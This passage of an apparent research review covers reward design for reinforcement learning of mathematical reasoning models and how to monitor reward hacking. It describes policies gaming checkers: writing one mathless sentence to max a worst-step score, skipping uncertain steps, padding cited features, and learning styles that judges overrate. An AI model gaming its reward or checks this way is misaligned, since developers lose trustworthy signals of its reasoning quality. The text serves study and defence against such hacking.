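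The run that gave flawed positives −1 from the start improved more slowly at first, which suggests that rewarding them helps early in training. By the end, though, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was clearly higher than with a plain final-answer reward, so the run supports rewarding flawed positives only for a developer who plans to stop training early.

A comparison of penalties for a 7-billion-parameter model also favours being stricter:

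| Reward for a flawed positive | When its advantage is negative | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (no penalty) | Never | 32.1 |
| +1/3 | Sound solutions are more than twice as common as wrong answers | 34.6 |
| 0 | Sound solutions outnumber wrong answers | 36.8 |
| −1/3 | Sound solutions are more than half as common as wrong answers | 39.6 |

The paper lists 1/3 and −1/3 as values of λ, but its formula gives penalties of 2/3 and 4/3. The harshest setting did best, and the table doesn't include −1, so the best value could be lower.

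*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. When rewards have only two values, the advantage of a right answer is

√(number of wrong answers ÷ number of right answers)

A single right answer among eight therefore gets +2.65, while each of six right answers gets +0.58. GRPO gives its largest advantages to the rarest successes, and on a problem far too hard for the model, a rare success is often lucky. As shown above, a penalty of 1 doesn't reduce this advantage if the group has no sound solution.

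The harm from rewarding a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer depends on the flaw. Rewarding a lucky guess mostly wastes an update, but rewarding a habit that works on many problems, such as inferring a rule from three cases, can lead the model to use it more widely. The argument that rewarding flawed solutions helps early in training is plausible for mostly valid solutions and weak for guesses, but a reward of 0 for every flawed solution treats the two alike. Giving credit for valid steps would provide the early signal without rewarding luck, if the step scores are accurate enough.

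### Dropping flagged solutions

Ye and colleagues use a process reward model to decide which solutions the policy learns from. Their method, PROF, samples eight solutions to each problem and keeps four, as close as possible to two right and two wrong. It ranks the right answers by their mean step score and keeps the highest. Solutions with one step, or with 30 or more, lose 10 points, which puts them last. One version drops wrong answers at random, and another drops those with the best-scoring steps. The kept solutions then get ordinary final-answer rewards.

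In the late group, a perfect step scorer would keep two of the four sound solutions and drop both flawed positives. In the early group, it would keep the only sound solution and one flawed positive, because it has to keep two right answers. Half of the positive advantage would then go to flawed reasoning, compared with two thirds under plain GRPO and 40% with the penalty from *FAPO*. If all eight answers are right, the four kept solutions have equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from them, however many are flawed.

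Real step scorers are much less accurate. When Ye and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of a base model's correct answers, they removed 65.88% of the correct answers that Claude identified as having flawed reasoning. Dropping half at random would have removed 50%. The filter would reduce the flawed share of the remaining correct answers from 26% to about 18%, but it would also discard about 44% of the sound solutions.

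Wasting a sound solution does less harm than penalising it. A solution that PROF drops has no effect on the policy, whereas a sound one that a judge wrongly penalises can get a negative advantage. Dropping therefore suits a detector that is better than chance but not accurate enough to base penalties on. With a much smaller step scorer, PROF still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five tests from 49.9% to 51.0%, compared with 51.7% with the usual scorer.

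The effect on reasoning was small. Claude found flaws in 8% of right answers after training with plain GRPO and 6% after training with PROF. Claude wasn't used to compute the reward, so this test is more independent than the one that used Qwen3-32B. But if Claude wrongly flags even 5% of sound solutions, most of the flags in both groups are false. Ye and colleagues also report that continuations from PROF's steps reached the right answer more often. Like the labels in *Math-Shepherd*, this doesn't show that the steps are valid.

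PROF may miss some flawed solutions because it uses the mean step score. A solution with 19 perfect steps and one worthless step has a mean of 0.95 and a minimum of 0, so the minimum seems better suited to finding flawed positives. Ye and colleagues chose the mean because it gave higher final-answer accuracy (51.7% against 50.9%), and they don't report which measure left fewer flawed solutions.

PROF has to generate and score twice as many solutions as it trains on, but it beat plain GRPO by almost two points in a comparison at equal estimated compute. When PROF kept four solutions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number sampled grew from 4 to 16, presumably because stricter selection increasingly favours solutions that the step scorer overrates.

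### Replacing the final-answer reward

Mang and colleagues removed the answer matcher from training and used their rubric reward model's score, divided by 10, as the reward. This can rank a solution with a wrong answer above one with a right answer, which the penalty in *FAPO* never does. On the reflected-point problem, a solution that undoes only two of the six rounds gets the right answer but could earn at most 7 points under the rubric sketched earlier. One that handles all six rounds and then miscopies a coordinate might earn 9.

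They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, once with each reward. On AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 of the 30 problems to 19. Plain pass@1024 rose too, from about 58% to 84%. The mix of flaws also changed:

| Kind of flaw | Trained on final answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected operational preconditions | 232 | 113 |
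| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance (mostly harmless slips) | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the extra slips to longer solutions, which have more places to make one. For most purposes, more slips are acceptable in exchange for a written-out derivation, because the reader then has something to correct.

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the rubrics and the training scores and also judged these results, so the choice of judge matters more here than anywhere else. Human labels for some of the solutions allow a partial check. Gemini wrongly accepted 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the model trained on final answers, but only 1 of 153 from the model trained on rubrics. It wrongly rejected 16% and 17% of their sound solutions, respectively. These error rates show no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model, so the gain in verified pass@1024 is probably real.

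The 71% fall in miracle steps is less well supported, because the counts in the table leave out solutions that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward can't fix those. The counts therefore exclude the flaws that the reward was most likely to miss.

The same human labels show a much smaller improvement in the share of right answers with flaws. People found flaws in 152 of 403 right answers (37.7%) from the model trained on final answers and in 153 of 457 (33.5%) from the other model, a difference that could be due to chance. Harmless slips count as flaws here, so the share with serious flaws may have fallen further. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304.

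These results are compatible. Given 1,024 attempts, the rubric-trained model finds a sound solution to many more problems, but when a user asks once and gets a right answer, the reasoning behind it is still flawed about one time in three.

This approach takes the most compute of the four. A strong model has to be run on every problem before training starts, and the rubric reward model then has to score every solution. The reward model also stays fixed while the policy improves, so it may score valid but unfamiliar methods too low.

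Other replacements for the final-answer reward can greatly reduce accuracy. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) replaced it with the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 14.2% of MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 39.8% under plain GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point.

### Ranking solutions with the same outcome

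Step scores can also refine the final-answer reward without conflicting with it. Adding the two together is risky because a fluent wrong answer can score well. When Ye and colleagues added them, average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.3%.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a wrong solution of this kind. The task is to maximise (wx + xy + yz) ÷ (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The solution assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The solution's steps are tidy, and it scores 0.736.

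Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the mean score of the group's wrong answers from the score of each wrong answer:

advantage of a wrong answer = GRPO advantage + λ × (its score − mean score of the wrong answers)

advantage of a right answer = GRPO advantage + λ × its score

Here λ is the weight given to the step scores. In the example the mean is 0.643, and subtracting it reduces the solution's bonus from 0.736λ to 0.093λ. Wrong answers gain nothing as a group, and the step scores only determine which of them lose least. The solution's score comes from averaging its step scores over blocks of three steps, with a deduction where they fluctuate.

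The method does much less about flawed positives. Right answers receive their full score as a bonus, so a flawed positive never gets a lower advantage than under plain GRPO. In the late group, with λ = 0.5 and invented scores of 0.9 for sound solutions and 0.6 for flawed ones, their advantages are +1.03 and +0.88. Training therefore shifts toward sound reasoning only slowly, and only if the step scorer detects the flaw. Subtracting the mean from the scores of right answers as well would lower the advantages of the worse ones, but Rezaei Ravari and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this reduced accuracy.

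With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PROGRS reached 74.9% on MATH-500 using eight samples per problem, while training on final answers reached 69.7% with sixteen. Without the subtraction, PROGRS reached only 67.8%. A version that dropped low-scoring solutions reached 63.0%, but it had only four samples per problem to choose from, so its score is weak evidence about PROF. A 7-billion-parameter model improved on MATH-500 but scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 66.0% for one of the final-answer baselines. The compute comparison doesn't fully count the step scorer. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues report only accuracy, so a developer can't tell from their results whether flawed positives became rarer.

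VeriGate restricts step scores further, using them only when every answer in a group is wrong. Before training, 42% to 46% of groups on the MATH training problems had no right answer, as did about 80% on the harder DAPO-Math. In these groups, each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, their credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, which the method compares with the credits of all the other steps in the group. A drawback is that the early steps of a long solution with mediocre steps can get more credit than those of a short solution with good ones.

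When the sampled answers to a problem include at least one right and one wrong, VeriGate works exactly like plain GRPO, so a correct answer reached by flawed reasoning still gets its full reward. But VeriGate offers an alternative to early help by giving credit for promising steps on problems where the model would otherwise need luck to earn any reward. The abstract reports that average accuracy improved by about 20% and 12% for the two models tested, but these figures are averages of relative gains. The published scores give average increases of 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points.

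Agrawal and colleagues tested whether the reasoning had improved only by the measure of the scorer that supplied the reward. On hard problems, the model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 from that scorer and 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*'s. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first model had evidently learned to produce steps that one scorer rated highly. *Math-Shepherd*'s scorer is weak at detecting errors, so the VeriGate model's 0.14 is poor evidence of sound reasoning, but any developer can run a second scorer as a check.

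### Choosing a change

Some tasks allow a more direct check than a judge. *VeriLogic* (2026) trains models on logic problems with separate rewards for the final answer, a proof that a program can check, and agreement between the proof and the stated conclusion. A right answer with a failed proof earns only part of the reward, but the program doesn't check every sentence of the reasoning.

For agents, a program can penalise particular actions. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained this way took one-sixth as many destructive actions as agents rewarded for outcomes alone. They also issued more productive commands, so they hadn't simply become passive. The paper recommends such a penalty only if a program can identify the action, completing the task remains the main source of reward, the acceptable alternative earns credit, and the agent can find that alternative early and can't easily fake it.

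For code, the test suite is the first thing to repair. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that 8.82% of the programs rewarded in training failed a stricter suite, and an audit confirmed that just under half of these failing programs were wrong. About 4% of rewards therefore went to wrong programs, which may be too few to justify running a judge on every solution.

None of these studies compares all four approaches on the same model with human graders, so the recommendations below rest partly on judgement. In them, "detector quality" means the detector's error rates on hand-labelled correct answers from the model being trained.

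| Detector | Task | Budget | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that checks steps or claims | Formal proofs, logic puzzles, chess | Low | Reward the checked steps separately from the answer |
| A program that recognises harmful actions | Agent tasks | Low | Penalise those actions and reward acceptable alternatives |
| A test suite with known gaps | Code | Low | Repair the worst suites, then measure again |
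| A judge that catches most flaws and rarely flags sound solutions | Mathematics with an answer key | Up to 20% more training time, plus training the judge | Give flawed positives 0, and try a slightly negative reward |
| A step scorer that is better than chance but often wrong | Mathematics with an answer key | Twice as many samples | Drop the lower-scoring right answers |
| A strong model that solves the problems and writes reliable rubrics | Hard problems where partial work deserves credit | High | Use the rubric score as the reward, and have people read samples |
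| A step scorer that works on hard problems | Problems with few or no right answers | One extra model to run | Use step scores only when every answer is wrong, with a penalty for flawed positives elsewhere |
| Nothing better than chance | Any | Any | Leave the reward alone and improve the detector first |

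## Watching for models that learn to satisfy the checker

Developers usually test a judge or a step scorer on stored solutions before they use it as a reward. The test measures how often the checker errs on those solutions, but training changes what the model writes. When the checker misses a flaw, the solution gets the full reward, so the model learns to write more solutions like it. The checker's error rate then rises even though the checker hasn't changed.

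Suppose a judge catches 95 of 100 flawed solutions, and the five it misses all cite a real theorem that doesn't apply. Training makes these bad citations more common and the faults the judge catches rarer. Once 80 of every 100 flawed solutions contain bad citations, the judge catches only 20, although it would still catch 95 of the original 100. J measured before training doesn't reveal this kind of exploitable error.

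### Early evidence

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models that predict which of two answers people prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, to imitate its preferences, then optimised answers to score well on the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which the researchers treated as the truth, rose at first and later fell.

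The simplest case is a program that samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities of different outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Then

true score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and is back at its starting value at d = 4. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

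Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early, because the true score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it suggests that a penalty can't replace a measure of true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained directly on preferences, without a reward model.

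The true reward can also fall abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments. In one, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and the reward was the average speed of all cars instead of their average journey time. Small models merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly as the models grew.

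In most cases, the faulty and true rewards had a strong positive correlation. A good correlation on stored examples is therefore weak reassurance.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of an agent that people had approved. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random bad agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. The detectors reached 89% on the easiest of the five tasks, but each fell below 60% on at least one task. Unusual behaviour is a reason to look more closely, but these detectors were too unreliable to use for deciding whether to continue training.

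### Training against a step scorer

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, set four criteria for a robust process reward model:

1. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics leaves the score nearly unchanged.
2. Adding a logical error lowers the score substantially.
3. Text designed to fool the scorer doesn't raise the score of an invalid solution.
4. Training a policy to score higher also makes its answers more accurate.

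The researchers tested scorers from the Skywork and Qwen families. Both did well on the first criterion, as rewording changed most scores by less than 0.1. On the second, inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen scorer's average score by 0.78 but the Skywork scorer's by only 0.15. The Qwen scorer also resisted the attacks used to test the third criterion.

Both step scorers failed the fourth test, in which the researchers trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME 2024 problems, using only a scorer's ratings as the reward. With a Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. That policy had learned to write a single opening sentence with no mathematics. This earned a high reward because the reward was the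 score of the worst step, and a solution that makes no mathematical claim has no wrong step.

To find out what the Skywork scorer had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems and scored them again. The starting model averaged 0.246, the trained policy 0.641 and the reworded solutions 0.472:

share of the gain lost = (0.641 − 0.472) ÷ (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

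So 43% of the reward gained in training depended on wording. The other 57% didn't necessarily come from better reasoning, because an invalid argument remains invalid after rewording. The comparison also lacks reworded solutions from the starting model, which would show how much rewording alone lowers a score, though the results on the first criterion suggest that this effect is probably small. A bigger limitation is that AIME problems were far too hard for this policy, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them.

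On easier problems, the damage depended on the size of the policy. When Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model as the only reward, their 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 31.16% on GSM8K, while a separately trained policy rewarded for final answers scored 71.11%. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 92.00% and 92.33%.

The scorer in that experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had been much better than *Math-Shepherd*'s model at detecting errors on ProcessBench. Yet the policy trained on its scores reached only 14.2% on MATH-500, while one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s scores reached 36.2%. With one comparison, the order could be due to chance, but it is some evidence against choosing a reward by its accuracy on stored solutions.

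A reward can also fail because of how it combines the checker's verdicts. *FAPO* tried rewarding the share of a solution's steps that come before the first detected error. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the checker finds the first error at step 7, so the reward is 0.6. If the model leaves out step 7 and the checker doesn't flag the gap, the solution has nine steps, no detected error and a reward of 1.

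The policy learned to write only the steps it was most confident about and skip uncertain ones. Accuracy initially rose faster than with a final-answer reward, then stalled. Skipping steps also makes the reasoning harder to check, which defeats the purpose of a process reward. In theory, the policy could also exploit the formula by adding trivial steps. Ten of them at the start of the original solution would raise its reward from 0.6 to 16/20, or 0.8.

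### Comparing the reward with an exact check

In most experiments, nobody knows the true quality of every solution, so researchers can only estimate how far the reward has drifted from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can check the reasons exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target. A model explains the decision by citing the features responsible. The program works out which features determine the decision and gives the model's citations an F1 score against them.

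Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.55. A weaker checker that tests only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives the model the maximum score.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different checkers, starting from a true score of 0.731:

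| Reward | Selection error before training | Reward at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Right decision only | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Cited features are enough | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| No important feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features when it was trained with the last two checkers. It learned almost nothing when only the right decision was rewarded, because nearly every attempt already had the right decision and 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. Training with a language model judge did no harm in this task, so models don't always learn to exploit the checker.

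*Selection error* is the chance that a checker ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured it on explanations whose citations they controlled, and recorded whether each checker tended to score too high or too low. These measurements and a short trial run together predicted the kind of failure but not its size. The checker that tests whether the cited features are enough did harm in all ten replication runs, and in seven the harm was clearly larger than chance would explain.

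An auditor of mathematical reasoning could use the same test. People would write sound, padded and subtly invalid versions of the same solution, and the checker would score them in pairs. This is much cheaper than a training run, although it covers only the faults that people think of.

### How judges' errors shift

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that scored medical and scientific answers against rubrics. The weak judge agreed with a panel of stronger models 76% to 82% of the time, and the strong judge 92%. In medical training with the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited by mistake started at about 39% and rose by about 25 points. The rise was similar for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel's scores for the policy peaked at step 200 when it was trained with the weak judge, but were still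 improving at the last checkpoint when it was trained with the strong judge.

The strong judge didn't solve every problem. Gupta and Joshi report that judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric itself is flawed.

Other checkers shift too. When a model used its own most common answer as the key, the accuracy of its rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that the shift also occurs in checkers that compare answers with a trusted key, because the evidence comes mainly from a judge without a key, tested outside training. They also report that people can deliberately make many language model judges approve worthless responses, and that larger judges are not reliably safer.

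Whether a model learns to exploit the checker during training can depend on the starting model. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), all three starting models produced some solutions that exploited the checker even before training. With one model, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded training. With another, correctness began to fall only later, and with the third, both acceptance and correctness kept rising. A checker that shows no sign of being exploited when training one model may therefore still be exploited when training another.

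### A monitoring routine

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robot policies, recommends scoring each attempt twice: once with the training checker and once with a panel that the policy has never trained against. The following routine applies that advice to mathematical reasoning and adds human audits:

1. Before training, set aside 200 problems. Have people label one solution to each by the starting model, and measure both of the checker's error rates.
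2. Choose a second checker, preferably from another developer, and never use its scores as a reward.
3. Every 25 steps, record the training reward, final-answer accuracy and the second checker's score. Also record the length of solutions, the number of steps and the share of nearly empty responses.
4. Every 100 steps, sample fresh solutions to the 200 problems and have people label them without seeing any scores.
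5. At each audit, have another model reword the solutions, check that the mathematics is unchanged, and score them again. Reword the starting model's solutions too, as a control.
6. At the end, measure both error rates again on the final model's solutions.

The intervals are a judgement based on how quickly models have found errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies exploited six of eight biases planted in judges, after 68 to 478 steps. In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. Auditing only at the end would have been too late in either study.

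The second checker can warn developers of a problem, but it can't replace people. Two models often make the same mistakes, as with Kohli's panel. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy trained against a reasoning judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that researchers used as the standard. Developers should avoid using the second checker to pick the best of many checkpoints, because repeated selection favours whatever the checker wrongly scores highly, as it did in the best-of-n experiments by Gao and colleagues.

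Rewording a solution is a narrower test. It can reveal that a policy has learned a style the checker favours, but it may miss invalid reasoning. For example, a general rule inferred from three cases is still invalid when reworded, and may still score just as well.

### Reading a training log

In this invented log, a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and the judge finds no flaw, and 0 otherwise. Each row covers 200 solutions, and "sound" means people found both the answer and the reasoning correct.

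| Step | Right answers | Reward | Reward after rewording | Second checker passes | Sound | Flawed positives the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 37% | 35% | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| 100 | 62% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 47% | 45% | 10 of 34 (29%) |
| 200 | 70% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 55% | 53% | 15 of 34 (44%) |
| 300 | 77% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 55% | 51% | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| 400 | 84% | 0.77 | 0.55 | 47% | 42% | 74 of 84 (88%) |

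The developer should stop at step 300 and return to the checkpoint from step 200. Between those steps, the reward rose by 8 points while soundness fell by 2. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* defines a policy as hacking its reward between two points in training if acceptance rises and true quality falls.

A fall of 2 points is four solutions, well within the margin of error for the difference between two such samples, which is about 10 points. The other columns make the fall more convincing. The second checker's pass rate stopped rising, and the reward lost to rewording jumped from 0.02 to 0.09. The judge also accepted two thirds of flawed positives, up from 44%. If the developer wants more certainty, people can label another 200 solutions from each checkpoint while training is paused.

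Waiting until step 400 would give clearer evidence, since soundness is then 11 points below its peak. But the model would have spent another 100 steps learning the fault, which would do much more harm than a pause.

By step 200, the judge already accepts flawed positives more than twice as often as it did at the start, which is a warning sign. Soundness is still improving, though, so it makes sense to keep training and audit more often.

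You can't detect this problem from final-answer accuracy, which rises in every row. The judge's count of flaws is misleading, because it makes the reasoning look much better when it is getting worse. From step 0 to step 400, the share of right answers that the judge flags falls from 28% to 8%, while the share in which people find flaws rises from 30% to 50%.

### Repairing the checker

After stopping training, the developer can correct the checker and resume from the last good checkpoint. Continuing from step 400 would be riskier, because the model has already learned to fool the checker and might find a similar way to fool the corrected one.

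**Retraining the checker.** Gupta and Joshi report fine-tuning a judge on examples that had fooled it. Across ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by wrong acceptances on two sets of problems. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Only one pairing of policy and judge was used to test the retraining during policy training.

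**Occasional trusted checks.** Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. When they did this every ten steps, accuracy improved late instead of levelling off. To prevent collapse, they had to use the correct checker every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the text that triggered the error. They tested this on arithmetic, where a program can supply the correct check. If the check had to come from people, they could hardly label the solutions for half of all training steps.

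**Editing the reward model.** Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, repaired reward models without retraining them. Such a model first turns a response into a long list of numbers and then computes the score as a weighted sum:

score = w · h

Here h is the list for the response and w is the list of weights. The researchers took pairs of good and bad responses in which the reward model scored the bad one higher. For each type of failure, they averaged the differences in h to find a direction associated with that failure. They removed the part of w that lies along those directions.

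Suppose h has only two numbers, one for validity and one for polish, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. A valid but plain response with values of 1 and 0 scores 0.8, while an invalid but polished one with values of 0 and 1.5 scores 0.9. Removing the weight on polish lowers the invalid response's score to 0 and leaves the valid one's unchanged. In a real model, the directions for validity and polish overlap, so this edit can also remove something useful.

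Liu and colleagues tested eight reward models on 13 types of failure, mostly in law, policy and compliance. They report in the paper's summary that, after the edit, the models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often on the targeted types, but the published results for the individual models average 24.0 points. They also write that the other types improved for all eight models, but their results table shows a small decline for three. On a separate test with mathematics questions, five models improved and three got worse, one of them falling from 36.2% to 28.9%.

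The paper doesn't train a policy against an edited reward model, so the method may fail in the same way that accurate step scorers have failed. It also needs access to the reward model's weights and applies only to models that output a score, so it can't repair a judge that writes a verdict.

**Using the checker less.** When Agrawal and colleagues used the product of step scores only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong, their small policy reached 71.00% on GSM8K instead of 31.16%. This limits the damage a faulty scorer can do, but correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning still receive full reward.

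Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable wrong acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. None of these defences has a strong enough track record to justify stopping the audits.

### What to report

Studies often describe their checkers too briefly for others to reproduce the errors. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, paraphrased here:

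| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its name, version, coverage and settings for extracting answers; how finely it judges and how long its output may be; the grader used for evaluation, separately |
| Checker errors | Both error rates, or J and its margin of error, measured on solutions from the policy itself, once when training starts and once when it ends; whether the errors are random or systematic, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections tested separately; attempts to fool a model-based checker; the share of invalid responses |
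| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; results for the final and best checkpoints; accuracy with one attempt and with many; the number of runs or the variation between them |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines that reward at random or reward only the format; benchmarks newer than the model and a contamination test; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | The accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the answers used as labels |
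| Data and release | Checked reference answers; examples from other models filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

The protocol also advises against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, as a sign that training is healthy.

Some of these items prevent specific misunderstandings. In one study without an answer key, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched wrong labels. In another, models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. Reporting results for each problem would reveal that loss.
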